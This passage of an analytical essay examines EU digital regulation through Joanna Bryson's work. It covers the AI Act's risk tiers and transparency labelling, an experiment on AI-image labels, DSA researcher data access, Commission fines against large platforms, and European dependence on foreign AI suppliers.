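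Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Haataja's company sells tools for AI governance, and the 2022 paper recommends compliance tools for small firms. ITIF's supporters include large technology companies. The German conservative MEP Axel Voss also repeated the wrong figure after it had been corrected. Voss (2022) put the cost of a quality management system at "at least €400,000", although the Center had written "up to" that amount.

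### Should duties rise gradually with risk?

The Act sorts AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of systems to count as high-risk. Haataja and Bryson praised this approach as simple and practical, but wanted companies' effort to vary more finely with risk. They worried about a start-up whose product grows from 4 million to 40 million users while its purpose stays the same. They suggested that a company could voluntarily meet some duties of the next level up, and that courts could treat this as evidence of care if something went wrong. Bryson credits the legal scholar Karen Yeung with the idea that diligence should match a company's own assessment of the risk.

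Bryson accepts that companies seem to prefer fixed levels because they want to know what they have to do. So far they have had little certainty. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) reports that the Commission was still taking comments on the classification until 23 June 2026. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the draft classifies a system mainly by the purpose its provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Tobias Mahler, a law professor who contributed to the same collection as Bryson, finds that the Act's "risk-based approach" combines several approaches that do not always fit together.

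In 2023 Haataja and Bryson attacked a proposal that superficially resembled their own. Parliament wanted to let the provider of a system in a high-risk area argue, in a one-page letter to the authorities, that it posed no "significant risk". The authorities would then have three months to object. Haataja and Bryson, by contrast, mostly treated the official risk levels as a minimum, so a company's own assessment could add to its duties but not cancel them. Their approach seems right to me only if companies have something to gain from admitting danger, and most do not.

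Lawmakers kept a version of the exemption anyway. A provider can treat a system in a listed area as not high-risk if, for instance, it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but never if the system profiles people. The provider must document its reasoning but does not need prior approval. In that respect the final text is weaker than the draft that Haataja and Bryson called "extremely problematic".

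### Do environmental duties belong in an AI law?

Parliament also wanted providers to report on environmental impact, and deployers to assess how high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights. Haataja and Bryson thought both concerns important but not specific to AI. Employers can discriminate without software, and data centres also use electricity to stream video. Putting these duties in the AI Act would give companies another reason to deny that their products were AI.

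This put Bryson at odds over the environment with Lynn Kaack, a Hertie School colleague who works on machine learning and climate policy. Bryson counts Kaack among the "well-meaning people" whose demands put the law at risk, and writes that Kaack is proud of how much her work disrupted it.

In "Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation", a 2022 article in Nature Climate Change, Kaack and five co-authors distinguished the emissions caused by computing from the effects of how people use AI. The same methods can help a grid operator balance wind power or an oil company extract more oil. The effects of such uses may be larger than those of computing, and they are harder to measure. A general law on data centres would not cover them, which is a good reason to ask about them when regulating AI.

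Bryson also claims in her chapter that streaming and cryptocurrency each use more energy than AI is likely to use by 2030. This is hard to reconcile with the International Energy Agency's April 2025 forecast that data centres' electricity use would roughly double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Her legal argument is better, since the EU already requires large data centres to report their energy use under a separate law. But those reports cover buildings, and only a developer knows how much energy it took to train a particular model.

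The final Act leaves most environmental measures voluntary, but developers of general-purpose models must document their energy consumption. The Act also keeps a narrower version of the rights assessment, which applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Bryson had heard that the assessment still covered hiring, but most private employers are exempt.

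### Software as a product

Bryson calls the AI Act "beautifully boring" because in her view it mainly confirms that software is a product. Companies used to say that they sold services, or that they could not be held responsible for software built on other people's constantly changing code. Bryson compares this to a builder blaming a collapsed bridge on a supplier's bad concrete. The procedure for high-risk AI does come from product safety law. A provider checks its system against the legal requirements, documents the result and attaches a CE mark, much as a toy maker does.

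Bryson is even happier about the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which explicitly states that software is a product. Someone harmed by a defective product has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Bryson treats the directive as a backstop for software that the AI Act's high-risk rules miss. But it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and someone wrongly refused a job or a loan has usually suffered none of these. Haataja and Bryson expected a separate AI Liability Directive to provide a remedy for individuals, but the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025. The Act does let people complain to the authorities. In 2022 Haataja and Bryson had found it "logical" to leave complaints out, arguing that ordinary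 users cannot evaluate complex technology, but in 2023 they welcomed the provision as long awaited. A complaint does not bring compensation, so people harmed by decisions about jobs or credit still depend on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung are more sceptical of the whole design. In *The European Union's AI Act*, they argue that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks to providers without enough oversight. In most of the listed high-risk areas, providers certify their own systems. Haataja and Bryson defended this as a way to keep costs down. They expected technical standards to draw on more expertise than any one company has, and market inspections to catch systems that fell short. But they admitted that industry could capture the standards.

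Self-certification is easier to defend for physical safety than for rights. Engineers can agree on how hot a toaster may get, but whether a hiring tool is fair is partly a political question, and the company certifying it has an interest in finding it fair. Bryson's own theory of deterrence implies that a company's promise about its product gives little assurance unless inspectors are likely to check it.

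### Were the rules on general-purpose models forced into the Act?

Bryson writes that worries about generative AI and artificial general intelligence "got shoehorned into the Act in the mayhem of 2023", after the release of ChatGPT. She had always had such systems in mind and thought the original approach could handle them. If a company builds a hiring tool on a language model, for example, the rules for hiring apply. She suspects large companies encouraged expensive rules to keep out competitors.

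Haataja and Bryson were more supportive of the rules at the time. They welcomed Parliament's proposal that developers of these models should document them for the companies that build on them. They objected to the Council's alternative of treating a general-purpose system as high-risk if anyone could use it for a high-risk purpose, because that would include every general-purpose system. Both papers argue that the danger depends mainly on the use, but only the later one treats the rules as an intrusion.

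The evidence that large companies wanted the rules is mixed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties for general-purpose models, partly out of concern for European developers such as Mistral. The rules also do not look expensive enough to keep out serious competitors. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from the think tank The Future Society, estimated that complying with Parliament's version would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed for a cutting-edge model. Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model has some transparency duties, but only those with the most capable models must also manage wider risks.

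The best argument for these duties is that some dangers exist before anyone has chosen a use for the model. As of 2026, the strongest models can work for hours with little supervision and can find and exploit flaws in other software. A travel company that builds a booking assistant on such a model cannot realistically test for these abilities, and the assistant's stated purpose would not alert a regulator. The developer can run the tests and hold the model back if necessary. Bryson's advice works well for hiring and credit, where the use creates the danger, but it does not deal with dangers that exist before a use is chosen.

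### Which duties apply in December 2026?

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, followed in August 2026. The main duties for high-risk AI should have begun then too, with another year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone both dates. Listed uses such as hiring would have until December 2027 at the latest, and regulated products until August 2028. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act High-Risk Systems* (2026) described the package in May as "welcome breathing room" for companies, and noted that the transparency duties kept their original dates.

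Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, found significant obstacles to putting the Act into practice. Haataja and Bryson had warned in 2022 against using missing standards as an excuse for poor documentation. The advice is still sensible, but the postponement makes it easier to ignore for most high-risk systems.

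## Do Europe's transparency rules work, and can Europe enforce them?

Article 50 of the AI Act contains its transparency duties, which already apply. Companies that offer chatbots must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Companies that make image, audio, video or text generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Organisations that publish deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people, places or events) or AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that the content is artificial. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

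The Act's identification rule is narrower than Bryson described in the 2024 article. She called it the one requirement for all AI, so that nobody in the EU would ever mistake a machine for a human collaborator, but a spam filter doesn't have to announce itself, and the Act does not bind people who use AI privately. Someone who makes a fake photo of a politician at home and posts it on Instagram has no duty to label it. The generator should have left a mark in the file, and the DSA lists visible labels on deepfakes among the measures available to the largest platforms, so Instagram could read the mark and add a label. But a screenshot removes any mark stored in the file's metadata, and some free generators add none.

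Many AI images will therefore reach people without a label. In Germany's 2025 election campaign, before Article 50 applied, the far-right AfD used AI images on Instagram far more than other parties did. Most looked like photographs, and many had no clear label.

### Do labels change what people believe?

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested labels on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Drew Dimmery works at the Hertie School, and the Centre lists the study as part of its research. The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards.

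Each participant saw twelve Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six contained real news photographs. The other six contained images made or altered with AI that had already circulated online, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, had a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". After each post, participants rated whether the event had really happened.

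The labels lowered these ratings by about 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations, which is a small to medium effect. The wording made no measurable difference. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general warning and don't think much about what it says. A simpler explanation is that the two labels were very similar, because the small print under "Misleading" also said that the post contained AI-generated media.

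### What happens to images without a label?

Seeing labels on some images also led people to rate unlabelled images as slightly more authentic, by about 0.019 on the same scale, or a fifth of the main effect. They probably reasoned that if the platform labels fakes, a picture without a label must be real. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same pattern in two experiments with 11,044 people, so it is probably not a fluke.

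As a rough calculation, suppose a feed contains 100 AI images. Each label lowers belief in one image by 0.091, and each missing label raises it by 0.019. The two effects cancel out when the platform labels about 17 images, and above that number the labels reduce average belief in AI images. This assumes that the side effect stays the same size however many images have labels, which the experiment cannot test because it labelled half of them. The side effect might well grow as labelling becomes more common, because a missing label would then seem to mean more.

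Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. A furniture shop will label its AI-generated picture of a living room, but someone who fakes a photo of a riot the day before an election will not. Labels could make people more accurate overall while making the unlabelled fake a little more convincing.

The increase was statistically significant only for real photographs, where more trust is a good thing. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, which could be chance, and the study was too small to establish whether the two kinds of image differ. A separate study by CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, had a more worrying result. Participants were more likely to believe false content without a label and to doubt true content with one, and overall they became worse at telling true from false.

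Readers' doubts about true content seem to come from the rule itself. If a newspaper illustrates an accurate report with an AI image, the label correctly describes the image, but readers may take it as a judgement on the report. In the larger experiments, labels also reduced belief in posts whose claims were true. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a second label for authentic pictures, such as "Human-made", because a "Verified" label removed the side effect in an earlier American experiment on news headlines. Someone would have to verify the pictures, which is much more work than asking companies to declare their own AI images.

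A survey also differs from a real feed in ways that could push the results in either direction. The researchers asked people to judge every post, whereas Instagram users scroll past most posts and may never notice a label. The posts had no likes, and the researchers had blurred the account names, which people normally use to decide whom to trust. Participants were 31 years old on average, only about 2% were 55 or over, and most were skilled internet users. The session lasted about ten minutes, which is too short to test what people infer from a missing label after months of seeing labels. The researchers also did not measure whether people shared the images. Instagram could answer most of these questions from its own records, but outsiders need access to them.

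### Who can see the platforms' data?

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers vetted by a regulator request unpublished data from the largest platforms to study risks to society in the EU. *Implementing Data Access of the Digital Services Act* (Darius and Stockmann, 2023), a policy brief from the Centre to which Bryson contributed, describes the conditions. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and publish their results free of charge.

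The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, but the Commission did not adopt its detailed rules on data access until July 2025 (van de Kerkhof, *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, 2025). Researchers could apply from 29 October that year. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator in charge of the DSA, gives examples of what they might study, such as how well platforms protect people from financial scams (*Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access*, 2025).

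A researcher in Berlin who wants data from Instagram can apply to the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, but it makes only the initial assessment. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European headquarters, usually Ireland, makes the final one. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, encourages researchers from other EU countries to start with their own regulator because it expects so many applications. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* warns that Ireland could become a bottleneck. In 2023, Darius and Stockmann foresaw the problem and recommended giving the Irish regulator more capacity than the others.

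Stockmann and Darius (2026), in *Governing Digital Platforms*, later interviewed people involved in Germany and Ireland and found that regulators in both countries rely on researchers to strengthen their capacity. This makes sense, since an agency may be unable to hire enough people who can analyse a recommendation algorithm, and universities already employ some. But Stockmann and Darius had argued for this kind of cooperation in their 2023 brief, and as researchers they stand to benefit from it. Interviews can show that regulators value the help, but not that it has led them to catch a platform breaking the law.

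For practical reasons too, researchers cannot replace a regulator's own staff. They choose questions that interest them and that someone will fund, and they may take years to publish. A regulator has to study problems such as scam advertisements even if no professor wants to.

### What can platform data reveal?

*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the kind of data that Article 40 is meant to open up. Dimmery is one of its 32 authors. The study examined 49 networks of accounts and pages that had misled people about who was behind them and had targeted Americans around the 2020 election. Thirteen were influence operations. The other 36 used politics to make money, typically by luring people to websites where the operators could profit from their clicks.

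Outsiders can count how often people like or share a post, but only the platform has records of who saw it. The records showed that these networks reached at least 37 million adults on Facebook, about 15% of its active adult users in the United States, and 3 million on Instagram. Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached. Rally Forge, a marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, ran the largest from inside the United States. All three spread mainly because ordinary users with no connection to them reshared their posts.

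These figures would be useful to a regulator because they show that a platform could remove 46 of the 49 networks and still miss the three that reached most of the audience. The profit-seeking networks reached 27.7 million people on Facebook, compared with 15.3 million for the influence operations. Yet Meta, which owns both platforms, publicly reports removing influence operations and often doesn't mention the others, so anyone relying on its announcements would have missed the group with the larger Facebook audience.

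The data also gave reasons not to exaggerate the danger. For participants who saw any content from these networks in the 41 days before the election, that content made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they saw on Facebook. People who had seen posts from two of the networks were worse at telling true information from false, but this link largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for pre-existing differences. The researchers caution that their data cannot show whether the networks changed anyone's mind.

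Meta supplied the data, decided which accounts belonged to a network, and employed many of the authors at the time of the research. Appel and colleagues could not check that the data was complete. Meta had not kept all of it, and despite repeated requests it gave only a limited explanation of how it identified networks. Meta also cooperated voluntarily. The DSA makes such access a legal right for research on risks in the EU, which is a major improvement, but researchers will still find it difficult to know what is missing. The study came out in April 2026, more than five years after the election.

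### Is Europe weak in AI?

Most of the companies that Europe wants to regulate are American. Whether it can make them comply is part of a wider debate about digital sovereignty. This is the ability of a state or the EU to decide and enforce its own rules on technology and to avoid harmful dependence on foreign suppliers. A common view is that Europe's own regulation has left it with little influence.

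Bryson disputed this in *Is There an AI Cold War?* (2021), written with Helena Malikova, the Commission official who taught the course on market dominance with her. Most comparisons covered only the few most valuable companies in each region. Bryson thinks this is misleading because a region that enforces antitrust law, which stops companies from abusing or unfairly extending their market power, will have fewer very large companies. As she explains in her chapter for Raue and colleagues, she and Malikova instead took every company that was defending at least two patents in 2019 in one international patent category that covers much of AI. They then added up the patents and the companies' market values for each region.

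On both measures, the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) was comparable to China. The United States exceeded all other countries combined. The remaining countries together exceeded Europe and China combined, which surprised Bryson more than Europe's result did.

The method corrects a real bias, but it has others. Market value covers everything a company does, so the method counts a carmaker with two AI patents at its full value, factories included, and leaves out a carmaker with only one. Share prices also reflect the strength of a country's financial markets, as Bryson acknowledges, and the total excludes companies without a share price, such as OpenAI in 2019. Patents are a poor guide to who can build the strongest models, because laboratories keep many of their training methods secret and much of the advantage comes from computing power and a small number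 of skilled people.

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. No European company leads in either group. Bryson and Malikova showed that many European companies had some competence in AI, but their measure would not have predicted this outcome.

Bryson also uses the result to argue that regulation has not held Europe back. The data is too early to support that argument. The GDPR had been in force for little more than a year in 2019, and companies had applied for many of the patents long before. The DSA, the DMA and the AI Act did not exist yet.

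### Can Europe make the largest companies comply?

Bryson's stronger argument is that companies don't want to lose European customers. The EU and its closest neighbours have around 450 million relatively wealthy people. Bryson writes that Microsoft and Google threatened to withdraw their services while the EU was negotiating the GDPR, but in the end they more or less complied because they preferred to keep those customers.

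Bryson sees the DMA as the next step. In her account, the United States invented antitrust law in the late nineteenth century because it feared that some companies were becoming too powerful for a democracy to govern. Around 2000, in a change marked by its decision not to break up Microsoft, it largely stopped enforcing the law against size itself and asked mainly whether consumers were paying too much. This left other countries to deal with American companies that the US government would not restrain. The DMA lets the Commission negotiate with such a company, easing off if it cooperates and adding penalties if it doesn't, with a break-up as the last resort. Bryson was sceptical at first and would have preferred more support for the Commission's existing competition department. She now considers the DMA and the DSA so much more important than the AI Act that she has suggested, perhaps half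 seriously, that the AI Act was a decoy to keep lobbyists busy.

The Commission made several major decisions in 2025:

| Date | Company | Law | What the company did | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Apple | DMA | Stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere | €500 million |
| April | Meta | DMA | Made users pay or accept the combining of their personal data for advertising | €200 million |
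| September | Google | Antitrust law | Favoured its own advertising technology | €2.95 billion |
| December | X | DSA | Sold misleading "verified" badges, kept a poor archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers | €120 million |

The decisions show that the Commission is willing to act against American companies. However, each DMA fine was less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue, and the maximum is 10%. Both companies changed their practices afterwards, even though fines this small should hardly deter anyone according to Bryson's theory of punishment. Apple loosened its rules for developers in the EU, and Meta agreed to offer users a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. The threat of further daily penalties probably mattered more than the original fines, which supports Bryson's description of the DMA as a negotiation.

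The decision against X is the most relevant to transparency. In a survey that Darius and Stockmann cite, 35 of 82 experts picked data access as the most powerful way to oversee large platforms, 25 picked audits and only nine picked fines. The experts were attending a research workshop, which may partly explain why so many picked data access. But a platform can refuse to hand over its data. The regulator then needs a penalty, and the Commission took two years to impose one on X.

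In January 2026 the Commission opened another DSA investigation into X, after users had its chatbot Grok produce sexualised images of real women and children. A label saying "AI-generated" would not have helped the people in those pictures. Rewording Article 50 can't fix this limit, which is a good reason to have the DSA as well, because it requires platforms to deal with the risk itself.

The American government has begun to retaliate against Europe's digital rules. President Trump threatened tariffs over them in 2025. That December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the DSA, and the two heads of HateAid, a Berlin organisation that supports victims of online abuse.

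Bryson accepts that there is "an enormous problem of enforcement" and thinks the answer is cooperation between countries. She gives a formula for power in the title of her interview with Gulan, *Your Strength Is Your Aggregate GDP × Your Motivation to Stay Unified*. Multiplying the two makes sense, because a rich bloc whose members won't act together has no power. Washington's threats are dangerous to Europe mainly because they can divide its members. A tariff on cars hurts Germany much more than Ireland, while Ireland has more to lose if American technology companies leave.

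The formula leaves out how badly the buyer needs the product. Europeans could live without Instagram for a month, and Meta would lose a lot of advertising revenue, so the EU has the stronger position. Its position would be much weaker if an American company stopped hosting a hospital's patient records.

### What if a government depends on one supplier?

People who want Europe to build its own models and computing centres base their case on this weakness, arguing that a threat to fine a company is not credible if the company can respond by withholding something Europe needs. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU and blamed the DMA, and Meta withheld a new model because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple released most of the features there the following spring, so the delay did limited harm, but the same tactic would work better with a product that governments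 used every day.

Schmitz and Bryson warn that a system may be vital to a government but worth very little to the company that supplies it. The company may then neglect security and support, lose interest in the product or go bankrupt. They add that an AI system on which a government depends can become a tool of "blackmail or ransom". Bryson told Gulan that everyone should be terrified that a foreign government might be able to "just pull the plug" on their devices or the updates for them.

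This fear is plausible. In 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court, but the court still decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a product of a company owned by the German government.

Bryson's own work therefore supports part of the case for European alternatives, but it doesn't show that Europe must build the world's best model. That would be expensive, and a European data centre using American-designed chips would still depend on the United States for the next generation. Most public offices don't need the best model. A model a year or two behind the leaders can still sort letters or draft routine replies.

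An office could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where no foreign company could switch it off. The best ones are currently Chinese, and Bryson told Gulan that local data can pull a foreign model towards a country's own culture, but that the original data will always fill in the gaps. Those gaps could matter in a model that helps decide who receives benefits, so staff would have to test for them. The office would also have to handle security and updates itself.

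The cheapest protection is probably making sure an office can change suppliers. It can keep its records in formats other software can read, insist on a long notice period in the contract, and retain enough people who know how to do the work. It should also run on its backup system for a few days each year, since an unused backup may not work when the main supplier leaves.
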